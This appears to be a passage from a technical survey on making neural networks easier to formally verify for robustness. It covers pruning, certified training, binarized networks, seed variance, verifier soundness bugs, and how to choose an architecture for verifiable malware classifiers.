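A verifier can settle more queries if it has more time or if the network is changed. Removing neurons, or training the network so that fewer neurons are unstable, can let the verifier finish proofs that would otherwise time out. Restricting the weights to 1, 0 and −1 can make verification more than a thousand times faster. Most of these changes reduce accuracy, though. The evidence that pruning alone adds proofs is also weak, because the number of proofs can vary between networks that differ only in their random seed by far more than pruning seems to add.

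### Pruning neurons and pruning weights

Pruning can remove single weights, by setting them to zero, or whole neurons with their connections. A little more training afterwards usually recovers some of the lost accuracy. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compared the two kinds of pruning on small fully connected networks. They used three complete verifiers, with a limit of 10 minutes per query and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

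The table shows their smaller MNIST network after the heaviest pruning they tried. The last row shows a network trained with a penalty that pushes unneeded neurons towards zero, before any pruning. The last three columns count settled queries, out of 19 for Marabou and 20 for the others.

| Version | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under one-step attack | Marabou | MIPVerify | ERAN |
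|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 32.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 34.6% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| 75% of neurons pruned | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 17.0% | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| Penalty only | 112 | 52,896 | 96.1% | 20.0% | 0 | 15 | 20 |

The neuron-pruned network is much easier to verify than the weight-pruned one, although it has nearly twice as many weights. These verifiers represent each ReLU with extra variables and constraints, which disappear when its neuron is deleted. Deleting a weight mostly just reduces the arithmetic. Weight pruning was more helpful for an incomplete version of ERAN, which computes bounds without searching. Its average time per image fell from 2.12 seconds to 0.23 with weight pruning and to 0.40 with neuron pruning.

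The penalty seems to account for much of the improvement. It left many neurons with only zero weights going in or out, and the solver behind MIPVerify could remove those by itself. Marabou's zero in that row is partly due to numerical failures, because Marabou sometimes stopped immediately with an answer that Guidotti and colleagues counted as a timeout.

Settled queries include those where a verifier found a counterexample, so these counts are not certified accuracies. Neuron pruning also nearly halved accuracy under attack, so the verifiers settled more queries about a network that was probably less robust. Lighter pruning helped much less. When Guidotti and colleagues removed half of a network's 224 neurons, the three verifiers together settled one query.

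### Compressing a network during certified training

*Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2022) aims to prune unstable neurons because they loosen the verifier's bounds, which ordinary pruning does not take into account. It adds a training penalty that is largest for neurons that are both very unstable and unimportant to the output, then prunes the smallest weights. By the time of pruning, a weight's size reflects its value for stability as well as for robustness.

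Kaur, Xiao and Salekin (2024), in *VeriCompress*, shrink the network while certified training is under way. They start with a large, randomly initialized network and a limit on the number of parameters:

1. Switch off enough channels and neurons to meet the limit.
2. Train with CROWN-IBP, updating the weights of the switched-off units too, so that useful ones can come back.
3. Every few epochs, switch off the units with the smallest weights in each layer until the network meets the limit again.
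4. At the end, delete whatever is still off.

The next table shows some of their results at radius 2/255, with IBP as the verifier. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. The figures for compressed networks are averages over three seeds.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 layers, full | 215,000 | 54.3% | 42.9% |
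| CIFAR-10 | 4 layers, compressed | 106,000 | 52.1% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 layers, full | 17.2 million | 66.3% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 layers, compressed | 1.6 million | 55.1% | 43.8% |
| SVHN | 7 layers, full | 17.2 million | 73.8% | 55.4% |
| SVHN | 7 layers, compressed | 2.2 million | 66.9% | 47.7% |

In all eight comparisons, the compressed network certified fewer images than the full one, by 0.7 to 7.7 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the seven-layer network cut to 1.6 million parameters certified barely more images than the full four-layer network, which has about an eighth as many parameters. Someone who needs a network that small may do just as well starting with a small architecture.

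Compressing a network during training does far less damage than some earlier methods that prune it afterwards. One of these, Hydra, cut the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network to a tenth of its size, and the pruned network scored 10.0% on both measures, no better than giving every image the same label.

Compression also saves computation. On a phone, a seven-layer network compressed by 90% needed 13.7 MB of memory instead of 68.8 MB and took 3.5 milliseconds per image instead of 6.4. The computation needed for an IBP proof should fall by a similar factor.

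### Is the benefit of light pruning real?

An early version of a study by Minh Le and Phuong Cao appeared to show that moderate pruning lets a verifier prove robustness on more inputs. The current version, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026), drops that claim and reports how much certified accuracy varies between random seeds.

They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seed, which controls random choices such as the starting weights. They used ordinary training and stopped once each network reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images at several ℓ∞ radii, allowing five minutes per query. They did the same for the task of detecting frost in photographs of the surface of Mars.

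In the first version, they also pruned these networks by up to 80%. They reported the most proofs at 40–50% pruning on MNIST and 70–80% on the Mars images. The MNIST results at radius 0.007 were as follows:

| Pruning | Mean number proved, out of 100 | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| 40% | 59.7 | 27.1 |
| 80% | 16.6 | 14.3 |

With ten networks in each group, the standard error of the difference between two means is √((s₁² + s₂²)/10) if the groups are independent, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. For no pruning against 40%, this gives

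√((28.9² + 27.1²)/10) ≈ 12.5.

The gap of 5.4 proofs is about 0.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The gap between no pruning and 80% pruning is 37.7 proofs, or about 3.7 standard errors. The data therefore show that heavy pruning does harm on MNIST, but not that light pruning helps.

The groups are not independent, because the pruned networks come from the same ten originals. A better comparison would pair each pruned network with its own parent. If their scores are positively correlated, the standard error is smaller and a modest gain could be real, but the correlation would have to exceed about 0.96 for this gap to pass the usual significance test. Forty per cent was also among the best of several pruning levels, and picking the best result tends to overstate the gain.

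The Mars results were less consistent than the headline suggested. At the two largest radii, the unpruned networks did best or tied for best.

### How much the seed matters

In the revised version, certified accuracy varies widely even among unpruned networks. At radius 0.007, the ten MNIST networks had almost identical ordinary accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but their certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks. On the Mars images, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

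Part of the reason is that Le and Cao tested at radii where certified accuracy falls steeply. On MNIST, average certified accuracy was 81.6% at radius 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008. At about 30 points per 0.001, a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in certified radius, or roughly a seventh of the radius tested. If most images have certified radii close to the test radius, a small difference between two networks can change whether most of them are certified.

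Le and Cao also split the 100 images in half and checked whether the networks that did well on one half did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so some of these networks are easier to certify than others. On the Mars images it fell as low as 0.311, and much of the variation may come from luck with individual images. If each network had an independent 50% chance of passing on each of 100 images, the totals would have a standard deviation of 5 from chance alone. The observed standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 at five of the six Mars radii.

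A proof covers one particular network, so an engineer could train ten with different seeds and deploy the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao object that this tunes the seed on the test images. That is a fair objection for published comparisons between methods, but for deployment on a task like MNIST, their correlations suggest that a network chosen on one set of images would keep most of its lead on another.

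They then compare these standard deviations with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points, and Le and Cao conclude that such results are likely to be unconvincing. That conclusion is too strong, because most of those papers study networks trained for robustness, which seem to vary much less. The repeated SABR and IBP runs described earlier typically differed by no more than a few points. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024), whose method passes whole sets of inputs through the network during training, reports five settings on CIFAR-10, and the best certified accuracy in each was at most 0.55 points above the mean. Kaur and colleagues report error bars of 0.15 to 2.72 points for compressed networks on CIFAR-10, and up to 4.38 on SVHN.

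Three or four runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but these figures suggest that changing the random seed usually shifts certified accuracy after certified training by half a point to a few points. A shift of that size can hide the gains of about one point or less from widening a large IBP-trained network, but it would rarely produce a gap of eight or ten points.

### Removing neurons without changing the answer

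Pruning changes what a network computes, so it can change how robust the network is. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) avoids this by removing only neurons that are stable across the whole perturbation ball.

A neuron that is always off outputs zero, so they delete it. A neuron that is always on passes its input through unchanged, which makes it part of an ordinary affine map, and several such neurons can merge. For x between −1 and 1, for example,

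2·ReLU(x + 3) − ReLU(x + 2) = 2(x + 3) − (x + 2) = x + 4,

so the single neuron ReLU(x + 4) can replace both. In general, if the next layer has n neurons, then n merged neurons can replace any number of always-on ones. Where a merged value could be negative, the method adds a constant to keep the neuron on and subtracts it again in the next layer.

Suppose a layer of 500 neurons has 300 that are always off, 150 that are always on and 50 that are unstable, and the next layer is the output layer with 10 classes. The reduced layer needs only 50 + 10 = 60 neurons. The method works backwards from the last hidden layer, so the layer after the one being reduced is always small.

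Inside the ball, the reduced network gives the same output as the original, apart from rounding, so a proof or counterexample for one holds for the other. Outside the ball the two may differ, so the reduction must be repeated for every image and radius. Average reduction times ranged from 0.14 to 3.5 seconds across the 12 networks in the study. Smaller perturbations leave more neurons stable, which allows a larger reduction.

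The reduction cut the number of ReLU neurons by a factor of 10.6 on average. The largest network, trained on CIFAR-100, shrank from 286,820 ReLU neurons to about 7,200, but a fully connected MNIST network shrank only from 1,536 to 992. α,β-CROWN ran about 1.5 times faster on average on the reduced networks and proved 346 of 359 queries, compared with 335 on the original networks. The speedup is small compared with the reduction because every unstable neuron remains, so the only saving is in computing the bounds for each case.

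The benefit was greater for PRIMA, an incomplete verifier that runs on a CPU. The computation it needs to find bounds grows with the cube of the layer width. Its proofs rose from 61 to 98, and 21 of the 37 extra proofs were for two CIFAR-100 networks on which it had previously timed out every time.

### Training neurons to stay on or off

Reducing the number of unstable neurons requires training the network differently. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues added a penalty that pushes each neuron's lower and upper bounds to have the same sign, so that the neuron is always on or always off. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* that these bounds change with the perturbation radius, so a network trained this way for one radius may be hard to verify at others.

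Their alternative needs no bounds. For each training image, it searches the perturbation ball, much as PGD does, for the input that makes the neurons behave most differently than they do on the original. It then trains the network to classify the original correctly and to behave similarly on both inputs.

Ideally, the search would count how many neurons switch on or off, but that count has no useful gradient. Liu and colleagues instead compare the neurons' inputs in each layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other. This substitute is imperfect, since (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a similarity of 0.9998 even though the second neuron has switched.

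They trained three MNIST networks for radius 0.3 and tested each on 1,000 images, with 120 seconds per query. The table compares their method with TRADES for the smallest and largest networks.

| Parameters | Test radius | Certified, TRADES | Certified, consistency | Under attack, TRADES | Under attack, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 0.2 | 89.5% | 92.2% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| 1.9 million | 0.2 | 2.3% | 46.3% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
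| 160,000 | 0.3 | 29.4% | 60.1% | 93.1% | 91.3% |
| 1.9 million | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 92.2% | 91.9% |

Consistency training and TRADES give nearly the same accuracy under attack, so consistency training seems to make networks easier to verify without making them more robust. It left more stable neurons than TRADES in all three networks at all three radii tested, so the choice of random seed is unlikely to explain the difference.

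The small network has far more inputs proved robust than the large one, although the two do about equally well under attack. At radius 0.3, just over half of the large network's neurons were stable after consistency training, but α,β-CROWN proved none of its inputs robust within the limit. This is one of the clearest cases of a small network having more guarantees, and the computation needed for verification probably explains most of the difference.

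Adding consistency training to Xiao and colleagues' penalty helped the large network most. It raised that network's certified accuracy at radius 0.2 from 1.5% to about 88% and lowered its ordinary accuracy by half a percentage point. For the small network at radius 0.1, it lowered certified accuracy by 4.3 percentage points and ordinary accuracy by 3.5.

Liu and colleagues did not compare their method against certified training, which does much better at large radii. At a radius of 0.3, the small MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues trained with CROWN-IBP reached 90.56% certified accuracy without any branching. Stability training looks more useful at smaller radii, or where certified training would lower ordinary accuracy too much.

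### Binarized networks

A more drastic option is to simplify the arithmetic. In a binarized network, every weight is 1 or −1 (or 0, in sparse versions), and every hidden neuron outputs one of two values, such as 0 and 1. Each neuron then only has to count. If its weights are 1, −1 and 1 and it switches on when

x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1,

then it is on exactly when at least two of the statements "x₁ is 1", "x₂ is 0" and "x₃ is 1" are true. The whole network becomes a logical formula, and a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, can search it for an error. Whole-number arithmetic also avoids rounding errors.

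Binarized networks were once harder to verify than ordinary ones. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, changed this by building a solver that handles counting conditions directly. In the example, once any two statements are true, it marks the neuron as on without looking at the third. They compared their networks with Xiao and colleagues' published results for ordinary networks of the same two architectures:

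| Dataset and radius | Size | Ordinary: certified | Ordinary: timeouts | Ordinary: seconds per image | Binarized: certified | Binarized: seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 94.33% | 0.05% | 5.5 | 89.29% | 0.016 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 95.6% | 0% | 157 | 91.68% | 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 80.68% | 1.02% | 7.1 | 66.42% | 0.015 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 59.6% | 24.1% | 204 | 77.59% | 0.12 |
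| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 45.93% | 1.86% | 66 | 26.13% | 0.027 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 41.4% | 9.6% | 366 | 30.49% | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 20.27% | 2.47% | 61 | 18.93% | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 19.8% | 5.4% | 422 | 22.55% | 0.18 |

Verification is 338 to 2,441 times faster for the binarized networks, though the two groups used different hardware and solvers. Jia and Rinard describe certified accuracy as comparable in most cases. That description is generous, since the binarized network has lower certified accuracy in six of the eight rows, and by more than 10 points in three of them.

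In the table, the large ordinary network certifies fewer images than the small one in three of the four settings, and in each of those three, timeouts could account for the whole gap. No query timed out on the binarized networks, and the large one certifies more images than the small one in all four settings. Timeouts may therefore be the only reason that the large ordinary networks look worse, although Xiao and colleagues tested those on only 1,000 images.

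Without timeouts, certified accuracy equals true robust accuracy, so it can be used to measure how much an attack overstates robustness. At radius 0.3, the small binarized MNIST network was 80.70% accurate under a 100-step PGD attack, 14 points above its true robust accuracy. The gap may be smaller for ordinary networks, because PGD follows gradients and has to approximate them for binarized neurons, which jump between 0 and 1 and have no gradient to follow.

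### What makes a binarized network fast to verify

Binarized networks can still be slow to verify. Jia and Rinard trained two small ones on MNIST without any defence, with almost the same ordinary accuracy and similar shares of zero weights (81% and 84%). The solver took an average of 756 seconds per image on the first, where most of the zeros were in one large layer, and 0.002 seconds on the second, where they were spread evenly across the layers. The total number of zero weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

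For the larger architecture, they also penalised high counting thresholds, because the solver can draw conclusions earlier when a neuron switches after only a few statements are true. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the strongest penalty cut the average solving time from 206 seconds to 0.009 seconds. Accuracy under attack rose from 15.3% to 24.7%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.2%.

Training for a larger radius also helped. When Jia and Rinard verified the small MNIST network at radius 0.3, the version trained for 0.1 took 0.071 seconds to solve and the version trained for 0.3 took 0.0006. For the large network, the solving times were 0.127 and 0.004 seconds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training for that radius instead of 2/255 made solving less than twice as fast. Building the formula often takes longer than solving it, so the total time for the small MNIST network fell by a factor of six,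 while its solving time fell by a factor of about a hundred.

Jia and Rinard suggest that robust networks react less to changes in the input, which lets the solver learn simpler rules about them. They also note that stronger training usually produces more zero weights, but this cannot be the whole explanation. The large MNIST network trained for 0.3 had fewer zero weights than the one trained for 0.1 (87% against 91%) and was still faster to verify. Each result comes from a single training run, but the pattern fits the evidence that training ordinary networks for a larger radius tightens IBP bounds.

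Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, also found verification fast enough that it might justify the extra difficulty of training. They tested MNIST networks and an aircraft collision avoidance controller. Test problems have remained small. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) still uses MNIST networks, with 10 images per network.

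### Searching for an architecture

One can also search for an architecture that is easier to verify, rather than shrink a given network. *DSRNA* (Hosseini, Yang and Xie, 2020) comes close to this. Its search gives each candidate building block an adjustable weight, computes linear bounds for the weighted combination, and adjusts the weights to raise the certified lower bound while keeping prediction errors low. The paper reports significantly higher certified bounds than earlier search methods.

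A search of this kind may favour architectures that are easy to bound as well as ones that are robust. It does not optimise the time a complete verifier needs, so its results are only indirect evidence that a search could find networks that are faster to verify. The bound is slow to differentiate when there are many candidate architectures, so in that case Hosseini and colleagues use a measure of how steeply the outputs change around each input. This takes less computation but gives no guarantee for the rest of the ball.

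## Which architecture should a security classifier use when its guarantees must be checked?

Researchers have so far verified only small malware classifiers, and current verifiers usually resolve a query about one of them in about a second. At that size, verification time is rarely a reason to prefer the smallest network. It matters more which input changes the guarantee covers and whether the detector needs a proof for each file it receives or only for a set of test files.

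### When an attacker chooses the input

Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often a proof would succeed on similar inputs, but it does not show whether the proof would succeed on a particular new file. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, point out that malware changes over time, and that an attacker can look for a sample that differs from the test data and for which the guarantee fails.

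A detector can avoid this problem by computing a certificate for each file as it arrives and accepting only files whose benign label is certified at radius ε. Suppose the network would detect a malicious file x, and an attacker changes x by at most ε to produce x′. If x′ had a certified benign label, the network would have to label every file within ε of x′ benign, including x, which contradicts the assumption that it detects x. The detector therefore never accepts a file made by changing a file it would have caught by at most ε.

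The certificate does not prove that the label is correct, so if the network labels a malicious file benign, it may certify the modified version as benign too. Some harmless files will also fail to get a certificate, and the operator has to block them, send them for slower analysis or accept the risk. If 20% of benign files lack a certificate, a service that scans a million benign files a day has to handle 200,000 uncertified ones. A timeout has to count as a missing certificate, because an attacker could otherwise search for files that the verifier can't finish checking in time.

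The two uses also require proofs about different files. In a test before deployment, proofs for malicious files matter most, since attackers rarely want a harmless file blocked. In the per-file scheme, the detector needs certificates for the files it labels benign. A single certified accuracy over both classes can hide a weakness in the class that matters more.

### What can the attacker change?

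A norm ball describes many program edits poorly. Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, verified malware classifiers on two kinds of data, and the problem appears in both.

The first dataset, BODMAS, describes each of about 134,000 programs by 2,381 numerical features, such as the file's entropy or the number of libraries it imports. Robinette and colleagues set each feature's radius to a percentage of that feature's range. For a yes-or-no feature, a radius of 0.1% allows the value 0.001, which no real file can have, but excludes a change from 0 to 1, which an attacker might make easily. For the count with the widest range, up to 4.3 billion, the same 0.1% allows a change of 4.3 million. Most of the features (2,091) are hashed values, for which a small change has no clear meaning.

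The second dataset, Malimg, represents each program as a greyscale image with one pixel per byte, resized to 64 × 64. An ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 lets every pixel change by one brightness level. Changing a byte of machine code by one can change an instruction and break the program, so the ℓ∞ ball contains many files that no attacker would use. The ball also excludes easy edits, such as adding a long block of unused data, because these can change some pixels a lot.

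The choice of which features can change affects the results far more than network size does. Robinette and colleagues certified 19% of inputs for their simplest BODMAS network when every feature could change by 0.1% of its range, and 96% when only the continuous and discrete features could change.

### Network size and malware features

Robinette and colleagues compared three BODMAS networks: one with no hidden layer, one with 4 hidden neurons and one with 16. Based on their layer sizes, the networks have about 4,800, 9,500 and 38,000 parameters. All three reached 99% accuracy after ordinary training. The table shows their certified accuracy on 100 programs, measured with the verifier nnenum.

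| Features that can change | Radius, as a share of the range | No hidden layer | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| All | 0.05% | 61% | 73% | 71% |
| All | 0.1% | 19% | 31% | 34% |
| Continuous and discrete | 0.1% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Discrete only | 1% | 68% | 90% | 92% |
| Continuous only | 10% | 56% | 81% | 82% |

Four hidden neurons make a difference of up to 25 points. Going from 4 to 16 changes the result by at most 3 points, which could easily be chance with 100 programs and one training run per network.

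On this dataset, the smallest network, which has no hidden layer, has fewer guarantees because it is less robust, not because of limitations in the verifier. Its output is a linear function of the input, so a verifier can compute the exact worst case. A second verifier, NNV, gave the same score in every row, and proofs took about a second or less on average for all three networks.

### Network size and malware images

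The image classifiers, which sort malware into 25 families, seem to show the opposite. Robinette and colleagues again compared a network with no hidden layer to two larger ones, which have a convolutional layer of 4 or 16 filters. The figures are again from nnenum, on 125 images.

| ℓ∞ radius | No hidden layer | 4 filters | 16 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 90% | 94% | 90% |
| 2/255 | 86% | 80% | 86% |
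| 3/255 | 82% | 66% | 64% |

At 3/255, the smallest network is at least 16 points ahead. Robinette and colleagues attribute the larger networks' lower scores to timeouts and recommend small networks for this dataset. At that radius, NNV took an average of 0.85 seconds per image for the smallest network, 82 for the middle one and 710 for the largest.

Small differences in this table are unreliable. For the network with no hidden layer, nnenum certified three to five points more than NNV at each radius, although both should be exact for a linear function. NNV also searched for errors with only 500 random samples in each ball, a much weaker search than PGD.

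MalBeWare, the malware benchmark in the verification competition, helps show whether the small network's lead was due to the verifiers. Its networks have about 4,000 inputs and between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters. They are probably the same three image classifiers, since a linear map from 64 × 64 pixels to 25 families has 102,425 parameters and a network with sixteen 3 × 3 filters has about 1.54 million without padding. The middle network would then have about 385,000.

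In 2026, the benchmark had 50 properties, each tested on all three networks with a limit of about 100 seconds per query. Ladner and colleagues do not report results by network, but their list of times falls into three blocks of 50 queries, each with a different typical time, which suggests one network per block. The times below are for α,β-CROWN and exclude its startup time.

| Queries | Probable network | Proved | Refuted | Typical time for a proof |
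|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | No hidden layer | 40 | 10 | 0.02 seconds |
| Next 50 | 4 filters | 39 | 11 | 0.32 seconds |
| Last 50 | 16 filters | 42 | 8 | 0.36 seconds |

No query timed out, so these counts measure robustness on the 50 properties, and they are almost the same for all three sizes. The small network's lead in 2024 may therefore have come from slower verifiers. This is uncertain because neither competition report gives the benchmark's radii. If the competition used a radius near 1/255, the two sets of results agree, because the three networks also had similar results at that radius in 2024.

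Most of the malware queries need no branching, since SuperSimple, which never branches, settled 149 of the 150. The remaining query, in the last block, took α,β-CROWN 35 seconds, and only one other verifier solved it. The choice of verifier still matters. NNV's newer Python version, n2v, proved all 40 robust properties in the first block and none in the other two. NNV itself settled 53 malware queries in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and 136 in 2026.

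An average over all the test images can also hide malware families that have no protection. At radius 2/255, Robinette and colleagues certified every sample from about half of the 25 families on all three networks, but none from the families Autorun.K and Swizzor.gen!I on any of them. An attacker can choose one of those two families. The dataset also contained no harmless programs, so a proof that the predicted family stays the same does not show that a detector would recognise the file as malware.

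### How much ordinary accuracy does size add?

A larger network might still be worthwhile if it detected more malware when it isn't under attack. Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, studied eleven malware datasets and found scores above 99%, with a gap of only 5.6 points between simple and complex models. Their simple models include 1R, which classifies using one rule about one feature.

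Bettaieb and colleagues conclude that academic benchmarks often overvalue complex models. But a gap of 5.6 points can be large in security. If the score were plain accuracy, a fall from 99% to 93.4% would mean more than six times as many errors. They also found that a few dominant features bias the results on these datasets. A simple model that relies on one such feature may be easy to verify, but an attacker who can change that feature may evade it just as easily.

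### Guarantees that hold for every input

Another way to cover new files is to prove a property of the whole classifier once. Chen and colleagues call this global robustness, and they define properties that match attackers' behavior more closely than a norm ball does.

One guarantee a security classifier can offer is monotonicity, which means that its score never falls when a chosen feature rises and the others stay the same. If the feature counts something suspicious, an attacker can't lower the score by adding more of it. Evading the detector then requires removing content, which may be harder or break the malware. A ReLU network without negative weights is monotonic for every input, but such networks perform poorly.

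Stability is more flexible. It limits how much the score can change when an attacker sets some features to arbitrary values. If each changed feature can move the score by at most c, k changed features can move it by at most ck. Suppose the classifier labels a file malicious when its score is zero or more, and c is 0.5. A file with a score of 1.8 stays malicious after any three changes, because the score is still at least 0.3. Four changes could lower it to −0.2. Each new file's certificate therefore follows from its score alone, much as in a 1-Lipschitz network, but it bounds the number of changed features instead of a distance.

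A third property, high confidence, applies only to inputs that the classifier rates as malicious with high probability, for example 98%. It requires that changing features an attacker can easily alter never switches the label of these inputs to benign. Such features can still influence borderline cases, where they often improve accuracy.

Chen and colleagues train classifiers to have these properties by repeated correction. In their example, a classifier looks for web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency, and its score should rise with the number of background threads, called web workers:

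1. A verifier searches for two pages that break the rule. It finds that a page with three web workers gets a lower score than an otherwise identical page with one.
2. The training algorithm adds a constraint that the first page must score at least as high as the second.
3. It trains the classifier for one more epoch under that constraint.
4. The verifier checks again, and the process stops once it can prove the property for all inputs.

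A classifier for spam accounts on Twitter satisfied five such properties at once. Its detection rate was 5.4% lower than an unrestricted model's, and its false alarm rate was 0.1% higher. These classifiers are sets of logic rules, not neural networks, so the result is not evidence about width or depth. It does show that someone who needs a guarantee for every input may do better with a different kind of model than with a different size of network.

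*DRSM* (2024) applies a different method, derandomized smoothing, to raw files. The method divides a file into windows of equal length, classifies each window separately and takes a majority vote. An attacker who overwrites one continuous block no longer than a window can affect at most two windows. Each vote changed from malicious to benign reduces the lead for malicious by two, so the attacker can reduce it by at most four. If the vote is 13 to 7 for malicious, the lead falls from 6 to 2 at worst, and the file is still labeled malicious.

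Computing the certificate takes 20 runs of the base classifier, one per window, and no random sampling. As with randomized smoothing, the size of the base classifier affects the certificate only by changing the votes. The argument assumes that the other bytes stay in place, but inserting bytes near the start of a file can shift the contents of every later window.

### What the proofs cost

Testing one network at one radius on 10,000 inputs, with Le and Cao's five-minute limit per input, can take up to 833 hours, or about 35 days on one machine. Comparing three widths at two radii with five seeds each takes 30 such tests, or up to 25,000 hours. Because malware changes, a security team has to retrain its detector, and each new network needs new proofs. Verifying a detector that is retrained monthly would take up to 10,000 hours a year.

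These are upper limits, and the actual time depends mainly on how many queries are hard. For the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 competition's certified-training benchmark, with a 1,000-second limit, timeouts at radius 2/255 took 183 hours for the standard CNN7 and 398 hours for the wide version. For the largest malware network in MalBeWare, α,β-CROWN would take only about three hours to run 10,000 queries like the 50 in the benchmark. Queries like the single hard one among those 50 would account for more than half of that time.

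The next table compares this with other kinds of certificate. It assumes that one run of the network takes a millisecond.

| Certificate | Time per input | Time for 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz network, one run | 0.001 seconds | 10 seconds |
| IBP, equivalent to about two runs | 0.002 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Randomized smoothing, 100,000 runs | 100 seconds | 278 hours |
| Complete verifier, five-minute limit | up to 300 seconds | up to 833 hours |

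The differences matter more when every incoming file needs a certificate. For a million files a day, a 1-Lipschitz network would need about 17 minutes of computation. A complete verifier that averages 1.2 seconds per file, as α,β-CROWN did on the largest MalBeWare network, would need 14 machines running all day. If every file took the full five minutes, it would need about 3,500.

Running an attack and a fast bound first shortens offline tests, because only the inputs they leave unsettled go to the complete verifier. If they settle 90% of 10,000 inputs, the complete verifier's total time limit falls from 833 hours to 83. Comparing candidate networks on only 1,000 inputs also saves time. If certified accuracy is about 80%, the sampling error is then around 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for 10,000 inputs. The smaller sample is still accurate enough to reject a clearly worse architecture.

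### When the certifier is wrong

A false certificate may be worse than none, because an attacker who finds a fault in the certifier can look for files that exploit it. Researchers found exploitable errors in the GloRo code described earlier, then wrote a replacement certifier and formally verified it.

Complete verifiers have bugs too, and these are hard to notice when the correct answer is unknown. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou et al., 2025) addresses this with networks trained to contain hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss, so any proof of robustness for these cases must be false. The benchmark exposed bugs in several leading verifiers.

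The 2025 competition used 50 cases of this kind. The verifier CORA reported 18 of them as robust, and NeuralSAT reported 12. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for all 50, although its team had proposed the benchmark. In 2026, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result on an extended version with 60 cases. nnenum gave two incorrect results on the malware benchmark.

Some disagreements come from rounding. Computers store most network values with about seven significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In this format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the next representable number is 16,777,218. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves the number unchanged, even though adding 2 once gives 16,777,218. Different processors may add the same terms in different orders. Kaulen and colleagues report counterexamples that caused an error on one machine but not another.

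CORA gained 180 points for its 18 false proofs under a strict rule for accepting counterexamples, but lost 2,700 points for them when the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues changed the rules so that a counterexample that works only within a tolerance no longer counts against a verifier that reports a proof. They acknowledge that the result in borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

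Most proofs concern an idealised network with exact arithmetic, but an attacker faces the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies how to verify the program code, including its rounding. It provides 912 test problems written in C and uses them to evaluate eight general software verifiers. Its largest networks have 170,000 parameters, which is more than the smallest MalBeWare network but about a ninth of the largest MalBeWare network. A small network is an advantage for anyone who needs a proof about the code.

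For larger networks, the certifier can reduce the risk by requiring a margin somewhat above zero to allow for rounding, checking a sample of the proofs with a second verifier that uses different code, and including cases with known errors in the tests. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. That program could be much simpler than the verifier and therefore easier to trust.

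### A procedure for choosing

The choice of architecture should come after several decisions about how the classifier will be used:

1. List the edits that an attacker can make at a reasonable cost, and choose a guarantee that covers them. This may be a norm ball with a separate radius for each feature, a limit on the number of changed features, or monotonicity.
2. Decide whether proofs on test files are enough or each new file needs a certificate. For the second option, set a limit on the delay and decide what happens to files without a certificate.
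3. Set the computing budget, including the cost of repeating the tests after each retraining.
4. Train several sizes for the chosen guarantee. Tune each one separately on held-out data and use several seeds, because changing the seed can alter certified accuracy by more than changing the width does.
5. Compare certified accuracy, ordinary accuracy, false alarms and cost. Report timeouts separately, and run an attack to see how much robustness the proofs might be missing.
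6. Test the chosen network on files collected later than the training data, with separate results for each malware family.

None of the studies above compares small networks, wide networks and large 1-Lipschitz networks on the same security data, so advice on which will perform best has to rely partly on results from image data.

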